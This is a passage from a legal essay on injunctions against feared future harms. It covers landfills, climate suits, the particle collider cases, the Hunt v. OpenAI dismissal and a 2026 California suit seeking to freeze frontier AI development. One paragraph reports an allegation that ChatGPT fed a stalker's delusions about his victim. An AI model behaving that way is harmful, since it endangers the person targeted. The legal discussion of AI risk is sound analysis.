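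Justice Ryan agreed with the result but wrote separately about the test. According to LexPlug's *The Village of Wilsonville et al. v. SCA Services, Inc*, a summary for law students, he thought the probability a court requires should fall as the potential harm becomes more severe. A judge could then issue an injunction against an ultrahazardous activity that could cause a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe was not highly probable. Otherwise a community might have to wait until disaster was almost certain.

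The intermediate appeals court had already reasoned in much this way. It upheld the order because an escape, though not certain, would probably be catastrophic. The state's highest court reached the same result under a stricter test, so Ryan's proposal made no difference to the outcome for Wilsonville. Later plaintiffs in Illinois have had to show that the harm they fear is "highly probable". Neighbours of a planned hog farm met a similar standard in 2003 with extensive evidence about their health and the value of their homes.

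### Quia timet in England and America

Nineteenth-century judges required even stronger proof. One American court was inclined to think the plaintiff's fears well founded, but refused to act because the harm had to be "not merely probable, but undoubted". Some modern courts have been nearly as strict. In 1989 a Tennessee appeals court required the injury to be imminent and certain, and in 1992 West Virginia's highest court required conclusive evidence of the danger. Smith (2005), in *Re-Validating The Doctrine of Anticipatory Nuisance*, blames this high burden of proof for how rarely plaintiffs use the doctrine. He found only two states, Alabama and Georgia, with statutes that specifically allowed injunctions against future nuisances, though others, including California, have general nuisance statutes. He proposes that judges weigh both the probability and the size of an injury.

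English courts have phrased the test in several ways. In *Hooper v Rogers* (1974), the defendant had cut a track into a slope near a farmhouse, and the owner feared that the house would eventually lose its support. Lord Justice Russell wrote that the probability of future injury "is not an absolute standard" and that the court should aim at justice between the parties. The Court of Appeal upheld an award of damages in place of an order to repair the slope, a substitution that English judges have a statutory power to make. The owner therefore received money for damage that had not yet happened, which he could not have recovered in negligence.

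Later decisions are more cautious. In *London Borough of Islington v Elliott and Another* (2012), a dispute over tree roots, Lord Justice Patten required the risk of damage to be "both imminent and real", partly because such orders can force a defendant to spend money on its own land. In *Vastint Leeds Bv v Persons Unknown* (2018), a company wanted to keep trespassers off a site in Leeds. The judge asked whether there was a strong probability that they would violate the company's rights, and only then whether the harm would be so grave and irreparable that later damages would be inadequate. Under that approach, grave harm cannot make up for a low probability, whereas Russell's wording would let a judge consider the two together.

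"Imminent" is also less strict than it sounds. In *Jockey Club v Persons unknown*, Mann followed *Hooper* in reading it as "not premature". A slope that will give way in ten years may meet that requirement if the owner has to begin repairs now. The Court of Appeal has added further conditions for injunctions against people the claimant cannot name, such as protesters. These include a "sufficiently real and imminent" risk, according to the law firm Cooley's *High Court Endorses Seven Principles for Securing Precautionary Injunctions*.

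The American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts, completed in 1979, favours weighing the factors together. Section 936 has a judge compare these matters before granting an injunction:

- the kind of interest the plaintiff wants to protect
- whether an injunction would serve the plaintiff better than other remedies
- any unreasonable delay or related misconduct by the plaintiff
- the hardship to the defendant if the court grants the order, and to the plaintiff if it refuses
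- the interests of other people and the public
- whether the court can write and enforce a workable order

A comment on section 933 adds that judges should consider the seriousness of a threat together with its imminence, because the more serious the harm, the less reason there is to take a chance on its being remote. SCA took the phrase "dangerous probability" from that comment, which the intermediate appeals court also quoted when it ruled against the company. The Restatement therefore supports Ryan more than it supports a fixed threshold, but it provides no method for weighing seriousness against imminence.

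A court that finds a danger can order something narrower than a shutdown. In *Harrison v. Indiana Auto Shredders* (1975), a federal appeals court thought a noisy car-shredding plant should have time to clean up instead of closing, because the plant did not imminently threaten public health. Such an order costs the defendant less, but someone has to know how to make the activity safe. The Wilsonville judges did not believe anything could make the site safe.

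### Federal injunctions after eBay and Winter

Federal courts use two closely related four-part tests for injunctions. The test for a permanent injunction, which a court grants after the plaintiff has won, comes from *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange had proved that eBay infringed its patent, and the appeals court followed a general rule that a successful patent owner gets an injunction. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule and required a plaintiff to show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that damages would be inadequate, that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that an order would not harm the public interest.

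The Court's wording, "has suffered", fits patent infringement better than a threatened disaster, though federal judges do grant permanent injunctions against future harm. Critics of the decision also object that irreparable injury belongs to the test for a temporary order, when judges must decide whether the plaintiff can safely wait for a trial. They complain that judges have struggled to say what this requirement adds once the plaintiff has won, and that some have taken "irreparable" to mean merely "significant". A plaintiff who fears mass deaths should have little trouble showing irreparability, since money cannot reverse a death, but will find it harder to prove that the deaths are likely.

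The probability of harm was central to *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The case concerned a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. The Navy was training with sonar off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals. Environmental groups argued that the sonar seriously injured the animals and that the Navy should first have prepared a full environmental impact statement. The Navy answered that in 40 years of training there, nobody had documented a sonar-related injury to a marine mammal.

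The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had long used a sliding scale. In *United States v. Odessa Union* (1987), it let a plaintiff get a preliminary injunction by showing that it would probably win and that irreparable harm was possible. A plaintiff less likely to win had to show greater harm. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Winter* that requiring only a "possibility" of irreparable harm was too lenient. A plaintiff must show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships is in its favour, and that the order is in the public interest. He did not say what percentage counts as likely. He also held that the need for realistic naval training outweighed any harm the plaintiffs had shown, so the Navy would have won even under a more lenient standard of probability.

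Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the Court had not abolished sliding scales. The Ninth Circuit has since kept part of its sliding scale. A strong case on hardship can still make up for a weaker chance of winning, provided that irreparable harm is likely. In 1981, the Eighth Circuit had also refused to require a better than 50% chance of winning in every case, according to a summary by Hall Approved. These rulings help plaintiffs whose legal theory is doubtful but whose injury is likely. After *Winter*, it is much harder for a plaintiff with a sound legal theory who faces a 5% chance of catastrophe to get a temporary order, however large the catastrophe.

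Standing can rest on a far lower probability of harm than *Winter* requires. The Natural Resources Defense Council once established standing with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 200,000, but a judge applying *Winter* to a single member could hardly have found cancer likely.

### The farmer below Lake Palcacocha

Saúl Luciano Lliuya is a farmer and mountain guide whose house stands below Palcacocha, a glacial lake in the Peruvian Andes. He feared that warming would make the lake flood his property, so he sued the German energy company RWE in its home country. He wanted a declaration that RWE must pay a share of the cost of flood protection equal to its share of global greenhouse gas emissions (Noerr, *Lliuya v RWE*, 2025). Studies he relied on put that share at around 0.5% since industrialisation began (Heuking, *ESG*, 2025).

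His main legal basis was section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which protects property owners against interference. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* notes that an owner can use the section against an "imminent interference" and that the person responsible must pay the necessary costs of removing the interference, regardless of fault. An owner can therefore bring a claim before any injury, when most American negligence claims would fail.

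The regional court in Essen dismissed the case in 2016 because it did not think RWE had caused the danger. It reasoned that the flood risk would remain without RWE's emissions, and that nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular emitter because greenhouse gases from countless sources mix in the atmosphere. The higher regional court in Hamm disagreed and decided to hear evidence, which according to the law firm Ashurst included an inspection of the house and the lake. It ruled for RWE on 28 May 2025, almost ten years after the suit began.

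Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) reports that the judges nevertheless thought German civil law could in principle make large emitters liable for the risk of climate damage in other countries. In their view, a company that refuses to prevent a threatened interference with property can owe its share of the protection costs even before the owner has spent the money.

Lliuya lost because the court found the flood risk to his house too small, so the judges did not have to decide how much RWE's emissions had contributed to it. The court's experts put the chance that a flood from the lake would reach the house within the next 30 years at about 1%, and they expected the water to be too shallow and slow to endanger the building. His side argued for 10% or even 20%, partly because thawing permafrost was weakening the rock above the lake. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the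 court followed its own experts, who saw no need to add this "climate factor".

Commentators disagree about how much Lliuya's case achieved, even though he lost. Germanwatch's *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025), from the environmental group that supported him, says the court "made legal history". RWE (2025) says campaigners failed to create a precedent. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025), by a commercial law firm, points out that the remarks about liability were not needed to decide the case and do not bind other courts. Verfassungsblog's *One Step Back and Two Steps Forward* (2025) finds the case's importance in the court's reasoning on causation, foreign harm and preventive protection. Morgan Lewis is right about the formal position, but the court was willing to hear evidence even though many emitters contribute to climate change, and another plaintiff with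 a more dangerous lake could use its reasoning.

American plaintiffs have had trouble getting courts to consider their evidence. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued power companies responsible for about 2.5% of the world's carbon emissions, roughly five times the share Lliuya attributed to RWE. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Clean Air Act had displaced the federal nuisance law they relied on. Congress had given a regulator the job of limiting emissions, so federal courts could not use federal nuisance law to set their own limits. The Court did not decide whether the plaintiffs could bring nuisance claims under state law.

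Lliuya's claim would probably have failed even under a different rule on probability. If his house were worth $100,000 and a flood would destroy it, a 1% chance of a flood over 30 years would mean an expected loss of $1,000, and the experts predicted much less damage than total destruction. But works at the lake would also protect everyone else in the flood's path, and their losses don't count in a claim about one man's property. In a public nuisance suit, a court can consider the danger to the whole community, as the Illinois judges did in the Wilsonville case.

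### A threshold or a sliding scale

Clark and Ryan agreed about Wilsonville, but their tests can give opposite results. Let *p* be the probability of harm if the court does nothing, *L* the loss if the harm occurs, and *C* the cost of an order that would prevent it. Under a fixed threshold, the plaintiff must show that *p* is high enough, say 75% for "highly probable". Under a simple sliding scale, the court grants the order if

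*p* × *L* > *C*

This formula expresses Ryan's idea, though he did not write one himself. It adds the cost of the order, which judges also consider under the Restatement. Suppose one landfill has a 10% chance of poisoning a town's water supply, and another has a 90% chance of covering a few neighbours' houses in dust. Closing either would cost $20 million.

| | Poisoned water supply | Dust on houses |
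|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 10% | 90% |
| Loss if it happens | $500 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss | $50 million | $900,000 |
| Cost of closing the landfill | $20 million | $20 million |
| Fixed threshold of 75% | No order | Threshold met |
| Sliding scale | Order | No order |

In practice, courts would seldom close the landfill over dust under either test, because those that use a threshold also weigh hardship. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), a cement plant was already covering its neighbours in dust. New York's highest court let the plant stay open if the company paid them permanent damages, which the trial judge had estimated at $185,000 in total. The choice of test matters more for the water supply, where a threshold would leave the town with a 10% chance of a $500 million loss that $20 million would prevent.

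The sliding scale follows from comparing the harm from a judge's two possible mistakes. A needless order wastes *C*. Refusing a needed order does net harm of *L* − *C*, since the loss occurs but nobody pays to prevent it. The order is worth making when *p*(*L* − *C*) exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/*L*. For the water supply, the threshold is 4%. Leggatt defended the ordinary civil standard on the assumption that the two mistakes are equally bad. On this formula, that is true only when the loss is twice the cost of preventing it, which makes the threshold one half.

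The EPA's warning about the drums matters because digging up the waste could itself poison the water supply. If the chance of that were 7%, the order would cut the risk only from 10% to 7%. That reduction is worth $15 million, less than the $20 million cost, so the judge should refuse the order or look for a safer one. A cap that cost $5 million and halved the original risk would save $25 million in expected losses. Ryan's test, as LexPlug describes it, covers the probability and severity of the harm, but a judge also needs to know how much an order would reduce the risk.

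A fixed threshold still has practical advantages. An injunction restricts someone who may never hurt anyone, and disobeying it can lead to fines or prison. A company deciding whether to build a factory can plan more easily if a neighbour must prove that harm is highly probable than if a judge may later weigh the factory's jobs and products against a long list of possible accidents. With a threshold, the judge also doesn't have to put a monetary value on a village's health, although "highly probable" is vague enough that people can disagree about what it means.

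Requiring plaintiffs to show a high probability of harm protects them least against rare, enormous disasters. If they have to wait until the harm is highly probable, any later remedy may be worth little.

### When the probabilities are guesses

The sliding scale is most attractive when someone can measure the risk, as engineers can from records of dam failures and doctors can from survival tables. For an unprecedented accident, experts may disagree by a factor of a thousand, and expected-value reasoning is then little help to a judge. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and an order to prevent it would cost $100 billion. The order is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1%. If credible witnesses offer figures from 0.01% to 10%, the expected loss is anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion, and the result depends on which witness the judge believes.

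Averaging the estimates does not solve this, because the highest estimate largely determines the average. The average of 0.01% and 10% is about 5%, which would justify the order even if the witness who said 10% had little basis for it. Plaintiffs would also have an incentive to find the expert with the highest estimate and describe the largest possible loss. If the feared loss is human extinction and a court treats it as unlimited, any probability above zero would justify any order. A defendant could answer that the banned technology might prevent extinction from another cause, and the formula would then support both granting and refusing the order.

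A fixed threshold is less sensitive to such disagreements. Every estimate from 0.01% to 10% falls below "highly probable", so the judge would refuse the order whichever witness was right. The outcome is predictable, but better evidence would not help the plaintiff unless it raised the estimate several times over. If the true probability were 10%, the judge would be accepting an expected loss of $1 trillion to avoid a cost of $100 billion.

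Judges can reduce the problem by examining how good an estimate is before using it in a calculation. The D.C. Circuit did something like this with Public Citizen's figures on tyre warnings. At Wilsonville, Augenbaugh could point to cracks, photographs and a dye test, and SCA's own samples showed that the soil was more permeable than SCA had claimed. A judge would have less to test if a plaintiff offered only a survey of expert opinion or, as in the Hawaii collider suit, a theory about a machine that had not yet been switched on.

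The cost of the order also matters, because a lower probability of harm can justify a cheaper precaution. A 0.02% chance of a $500 million loss would justify an order to install monitoring wells for $100,000, and the wells might also show whether the danger was real. Closing the site for $20 million would require a 4% chance of the same loss. A judge who doubts the estimates therefore has good reason to begin with inspection or testing, if the results would arrive before the harm.

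## Two suits in Hawaii to stop a technology: the particle collider and ChatGPT

In March 2008 two residents of Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, asked a federal court in Honolulu to stop a particle collider in Europe that they thought might destroy the Earth. In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, another Hawaii resident, asked the same court to keep ChatGPT out of the state. Hunt is a lawyer, and all three represented themselves. The judges dismissed both complaints without deciding how likely the feared harm was.

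### Strangelets, black holes and monopoles

The machine was the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets near Geneva in which physicists collide beams of subatomic particles. CERN, a research organisation that then had 20 European member states, built and runs it. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Chief Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii set out the plaintiffs' three fears. A collision might create a strangelet, a lump of exotic matter that would convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. It might also create a tiny black hole into which the Earth would fall, or a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, which would start a runaway reaction. Wagner and Sancho acknowledged that scientists had competing theories about what the collisions would do.

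The U.S. Department of Energy answered with a CERN safety report that found "no basis for any concerns". *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law professor's study of the dispute, shows how often the reasons behind such assurances had changed. In 1999 physicists reviewing an earlier collider on Long Island said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists calculated that if space has extra hidden dimensions, the new collider might make one every second. CERN's 2003 safety study accepted that possibility but argued that the black holes would quickly evaporate, a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974 but nobody had observed. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had supported Hawking's prediction, co-wrote a paper that called it an open question whether black holes evaporate, though he later said that physics would have to be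 very weird for them not to.

In 2008 Steven Giddings, one of the theorists behind the 2001 calculation, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN asked what would happen if the black holes lasted. Atoms are mostly empty space, so a black hole far smaller than an atom would seldom hit anything it could swallow and would grow slowly. In a universe with seven dimensions, it would need at least six billion years to threaten the Earth. With five dimensions, it might need only 300,000 years, which they thought too short to be reassuring.

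They therefore turned to cosmic rays, natural particles that strike the Earth and the stars with at least as much energy as the collider's beams. The argument was that if such collisions made dangerous black holes, the Earth would already be gone. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might fly out of the Earth, while the collider's head-on collisions could leave one almost at rest. Giddings and Mangano needed objects dense enough to stop such a fast black hole. They found eight white dwarfs, the compact remains of burnt-out stars, with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. They concluded that the collider posed no significant risk because those stars still exist.

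CERN's safety group relied on their paper and wrote that there was "no conceivable danger". CERN's scientific policy committee then endorsed the group's report, saying it excluded any possibility of danger. Each statement was stronger than the last, though the main evidence had not changed.

Two outsiders disagreed. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist, calculated that the world might end a little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, argued only that some risk remained, and proposed raising the energy in steps. Giddings and Mangano answered one of Plaga's two arguments within 19 days but did not answer the other, that very small black holes might pass through white dwarfs too. The collider has run at close to its full design energy since 2015, so Rössler's five years have passed, but safe operation so far cannot rule out the slower scenarios.

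### Why no judge ruled on the physics

CERN has treaty immunity from lawsuits in Switzerland and France. A Swiss suit failed for that reason, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an interim order in an e-mail that gave no reasons. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in 2010. It held that the size of a feared harm, even the end of the Earth, does not excuse the complainant from explaining coherently how the experiments could cause it.

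In Hawaii, Wagner and Sancho sued CERN and the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before taking it. Johnson notes that even if they had won, the statute would have required only a pause for the study.

Gillmor dismissed the case in September 2008 because the American role in the collider was too small to make it a major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and earlier courts had found no major federal action where the federal share was 10%. The United States also had no vote in CERN's governing council. The plaintiffs had cited European policy documents on the precautionary principle, but Gillmor held that these were not part of American law.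 She wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists" but that Congress had not passed the statute to bring that debate into federal court. A week earlier, an electrical fault had released helium into the tunnel and put the collider out of action. The repairs delayed the first collisions by more than a year.

In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Wagner lacked standing because he had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear is not an injury in fact. He would have lost even if the fear had been well founded, because the U.S. government did not control the collider and nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so an order in his favour would not have affected the collider's operation.

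The second reason is convincing and would have been enough to decide the case. The judges gave the first a few lines. They did not discuss the safety studies, ask whether a lower probability should suffice when the harm is graver, or object that the end of the world would affect everyone and not just Wagner. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

### When every expert has a stake

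Johnson wanted to help a future judge who could not dismiss such a case on jurisdictional grounds. He first asked whether a court may forbid conduct merely because it is unreasonably dangerous. Courts rarely do, but he found an exception in *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946). A coal company was removing the pillars that held up its mine, and a railway feared a landslide onto its track. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge refused an injunction because a slide was unlikely to coincide with a passing train. The federal appeals court agreed that a disaster was unlikely but reversed the decision, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

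Taken literally, that sentence would require closing every railway and every mine. It also predates *Winter*'s requirement that irreparable harm be likely. Johnson thought a judge might need to find only "serious questions" about safety and a balance of hardship tipping sharply towards the plaintiff, but after *Winter* those two findings alone are not enough.

A judge might instead try to compare costs and benefits, as Richard Posner, a federal judge and scholar of law and economics, had done for the Long Island collider. He put its benefits at $2.1 billion, its costs at $1.7 billion and the loss from human extinction at $500 trillion. He assumed a one-in-a-million chance of disaster over ten years, which makes the expected loss $500 million and gives the collider a net loss of $100 million. Posner said that his figure for the benefits was arbitrary. Johnson raised it to $3 billion, cut the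 value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. If a life were instead valued at $5 million, the figure economists infer from the wages of people in dangerous jobs, the expected loss would be $30 billion and the collider would look indefensible.

Posner doubled the loss to allow for future generations, but Johnson's total appears to leave that out. Correcting the error reduces the gain to about $950 million, which still supports Johnson's conclusion that small changes in invented numbers reverse the answer.

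Experts cannot easily settle the matter either. Under *Daubert*, the Supreme Court's 1993 decision on scientific testimony, federal judges consider whether a theory is testable, peer-reviewed and generally accepted by scientists. Here the decisive test would be to run the collider, which would destroy the court along with everything else if the plaintiffs were right. Particle physicists accepted the safety argument, but their acceptance was itself in dispute, and many of their careers depended on the collider. In Johnson's view, nearly every possible witness feared either losing their livelihood or dying.

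He suggests that the judge should examine the scientists and their work and leave the physics alone. This involves four questions:

1. Is the underlying theory too new or too unsettled to rely on? The safety argument had changed twice in nine years.

2. Could the particular work contain mistakes? In 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of five megatons for a hydrogen bomb test and got 15, because they had left one form of lithium out of their model.

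3. Could group loyalty or wishful thinking have affected the scientists' judgment? A CERN physicist giving a talk on safety called the critics "nuts".

4. Do the people vouching for safety gain from the project? All five members of CERN's 2008 safety group worked in its theory division, and Giddings had secured a visiting post there before he began the paper.

The second question matters most when the official risk is tiny. Johnson takes the reasoning from three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert's figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound, so the full probability of disaster has two parts:

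*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster if sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(disaster if flawed) × *P*(flawed)

Suppose that physicists put the risk of disaster at one in a billion, that their argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster would be one in 10,000 if it were. The total risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the physicists' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed. Ord and his colleagues cite a retraction rate of about 6.3 per 100,000 papers in the life sciences as a rough minimum for how often published arguments fail. But nobody has a comparable source for the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and a flawed argument for a machine's safety does not make the machine dangerous.

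Johnson's best example of bias is from the Long Island collider. Physicists there, most of whom planned to use the machine, calculated under one set of assumptions that the chance of catastrophe was below one in 5,000, and called this a comfortable margin. With six billion people alive, a one in 5,000 risk means 1.2 million expected deaths. After the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent criticised their reasoning, they revised the limit to one in 50,000 and dropped the claim that the margin was comfortable.

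Judges are used to questions about conflicts of interest and suppressed doubts, and they can order people to hand over documents and testify. The answers would help a judge decide how far to trust a reassurance, but not how probable the disaster is. Almost any large project would look suspect, because it employs most of the people who understand it. Johnson thought the odds of disaster were slim and took no position on whether a court should stop the collider. His questions better support an order for an independent review than a shutdown. The physicist Francesco Calogero had proposed one version of such a review, in which one team assesses the danger objectively and another tries to prove that the experiment is unsafe.

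With AI, the experts' interests do not all favor reassurance. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A judge would normally give more weight to a warning against the speaker's interest than to a reassurance that serves it, although a company may benefit from making its product sound powerful.

### Keeping ChatGPT out of Hawaii

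Hunt built much of his case on such warnings. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an opinion article for Scientific American, he said he had spent two years trying to get state legislators to regulate AI, but the bills had died early. He wanted ChatGPT barred from Hawaii until OpenAI kept what he described as its own promises, including a commitment to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. He also wanted changes to the company's governance, safeguards against election manipulation, and protection for Hawaii's culture and natural resources.

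Hunt's amended complaint of 22 May 2025 made five claims under state law. The first was public nuisance, and the second relied on the public trust doctrine, which requires the state to protect natural resources for its people. The other three were that ChatGPT's design was defective, that OpenAI had failed to warn users of its dangers, and that the company had designed it negligently.

In June, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all of Hunt's claims. It argued that Hunt had no injury and that an order against one company would not remove the danger. MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) quotes its argument that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product. The point about lawfulness is unpersuasive, because the Illinois courts closed the Wilsonville landfill even though it had state permits. The point about abstract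 harm is persuasive, because the villagers at Wilsonville could point to particular chemicals above a particular mine, while Hunt's complaint described nothing so definite.

Hunt replied that Hawaii's courts had already established the law he needed. According to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025), he relied partly on the 2024 Nāwahine settlement, in which Hawaii's transport department agreed with a group of young people to cut its emissions. A settlement binds only its parties, and the defendant in that case was a state agency.

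### "Could", "may" and "potential"

Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) on 17 September 2025. She held that Hunt lacked standing and gave three reasons.

First, the harms were speculative. Otake italicized the hedging words in the complaint's claims that professional jobs "could" face disruption, that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and that they had the "potential" to worsen inequality. She applied the "certainly impending" test from *Clapper* and did not mention the more lenient alternative, a "substantial risk". That omission might matter for a better complaint, but Hunt had given no probabilities and had not explained how or when any of these harms would happen to him.

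Second, the harms were not personal. Hunt argued that his expertise in AI safety and his years of campaigning gave him a stake, but Otake answered that knowing a lot about a problem does not make someone its victim. She also faulted him for not showing that he would suffer differently from other residents. That requirement was stricter than necessary, since a widely shared harm can still be personal. Hunt's more basic problem was that he described risks to Hawaii's tourism, language and elections but did not say he expected to lose his own job or savings.

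Third, an injunction would not have helped much, since other companies with comparable systems could keep operating in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where it was enough that a court order would reduce global warming slightly. Otake distinguished it because Congress had specifically authorised that kind of challenge. The cases also differ in practice, because cleaner American cars would reduce total emissions at least a little, whereas people who lost ChatGPT could switch to a rival chatbot the same day, and the risk might not fall at all. The plaintiffs who sued in California in November 2026 partly avoid this problem by naming five companies.

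Otake gave Hunt until 8 October to amend every claim except the one under the public trust doctrine, which she held applies to the state, not to private companies. Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports that Hunt filed a new complaint and again asked for an order to stop the use of ChatGPT in Hawaii, and that on 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond. OpenAI repeated its argument that possible future harms are not an injury and that an order against it alone would not cure them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). No ruling on the new complaint or the renewed request appears to have been reported since.

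Hunt may have hurt his chances by choosing federal court. He pointed out that Hawaii's courts are more generous about standing, and Otake replied that a federal plaintiff must meet the stricter federal rule. In a 1982 case about access to a beach, Hawaii's highest court let members of the public sue over a public nuisance without an injury different in kind from everyone else's, if they had some actual injury. If Hunt had sued in state court, OpenAI could have tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge who found no standing would have had to send it back. Hunt would still have needed to show some injury of his own and prove his claims.

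### The political question defence

OpenAI also argued for dismissal under the political question doctrine, which bars federal courts from deciding matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, or for which no workable legal standard exists. The company said that regulating AI was such a matter. Hunt wrote that he was not comfortable leaving it to politicians who had done nothing, which explains why he sued but does not answer the legal argument. Otake did not decide the question because an amended complaint might make it irrelevant.

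Climate cases suggest that the defence could succeed or fail. In September 2009 a federal judge in California accepted it in a nuisance suit by Kivalina, an Alaskan village losing its land to the sea. The same month, a federal appeals court in New York rejected it in the states' suit against power companies, which the Supreme Court later ended on other grounds. The outcome may depend largely on the order the plaintiff wants. Judges routinely decide whether a product's maker took reasonable care, but they have no legal rule for deciding what share of its computing power a company should spend on safety research, or how its board should work. A request to fix an identified defect would therefore be easier to defend than Hunt's request.

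### A remote risk and a named stalker

Other federal judges have been unwilling to treat complaints about AI in general as lawsuits. In *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), which Otake quoted, a judge in California told the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting" and dismissed their complaint about AI's risks to humanity.

In the much narrower *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024), two news publishers said that OpenAI had removed authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before using them to train ChatGPT. They wanted damages, and an injunction in case ChatGPT reproduced the articles without that information. Judge Colleen McMahon in New York held that they lacked standing for either. Following *TransUnion*, she found that the removal alone caused no concrete harm. On the injunction, she thought the chance that ChatGPT would copy one of their articles was remote,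 given how much other material it draws on. Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court let the news site *The Intercept* pursue a similar claim, reasoning that the harm resembled ordinary copyright infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025) listed *Raw Story* as on appeal that September.

A plaintiff who can identify the victim and the source of the danger is in a much better position. In April 2026 a woman told a California state court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her, that it had fed his delusions about her, and that she was in immediate danger now that he had left a mental health facility. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Like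 Hunt, she feared a future harm, but she said the harassment had already begun. The order affected one account, which OpenAI had already suspended.

### Engineered bacteria and the duty to study first

Opponents of another new technology did win an injunction without proving that harm was likely. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved a University of California experiment to spray potato plants with bacteria engineered to make frost less likely to form. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, feared that the bacteria would spread. It sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, the statute that Wagner and Sancho later used.

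In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order stopping the experiment until NIH had properly assessed the risks. The judges found that NIH had hardly considered whether the bacteria might travel beyond the field, but they did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. They also lifted a wider order that had barred NIH from approving any other release of engineered organisms. The scientists planted their potatoes in 1987, after further government review.

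Under the statute, Rifkin's group had to show a gap in an agency's paperwork, which a judge can find by reading it, and did not have to predict what the bacteria would do. But the statute applies only to federal agencies. The university needed the NIH's approval for the experiment because it received NIH funds. CERN did not need federal approval to switch on its collider, and OpenAI did not need it to offer ChatGPT in Hawaii.

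*Heckler* is also a weaker precedent now. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), a case about genetically engineered alfalfa, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who proves an agency skipped a required study must still pass the ordinary four-part test for an injunction, which includes showing irreparable injury. In 2025 the Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies about how much a study must cover. Opponents of a release like the one in 1983 might still win an order for a better assessment, but to halt the experiment in the meantime they would also need evidence that it was likely to harm them.

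## The California suit to freeze frontier AI models

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from building AI systems more powerful than the ones they already had. The plaintiffs in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the online child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Unlike Tamlyn Hunt, who represented himself in federal court in Hawaii, they have a legal team that includes Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and they sued in state court under a state statute.

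The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best system on the day of filing. The other would bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the day after the filing that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. No ruling appears to have been reported since.

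### Many small incidents and one large fear

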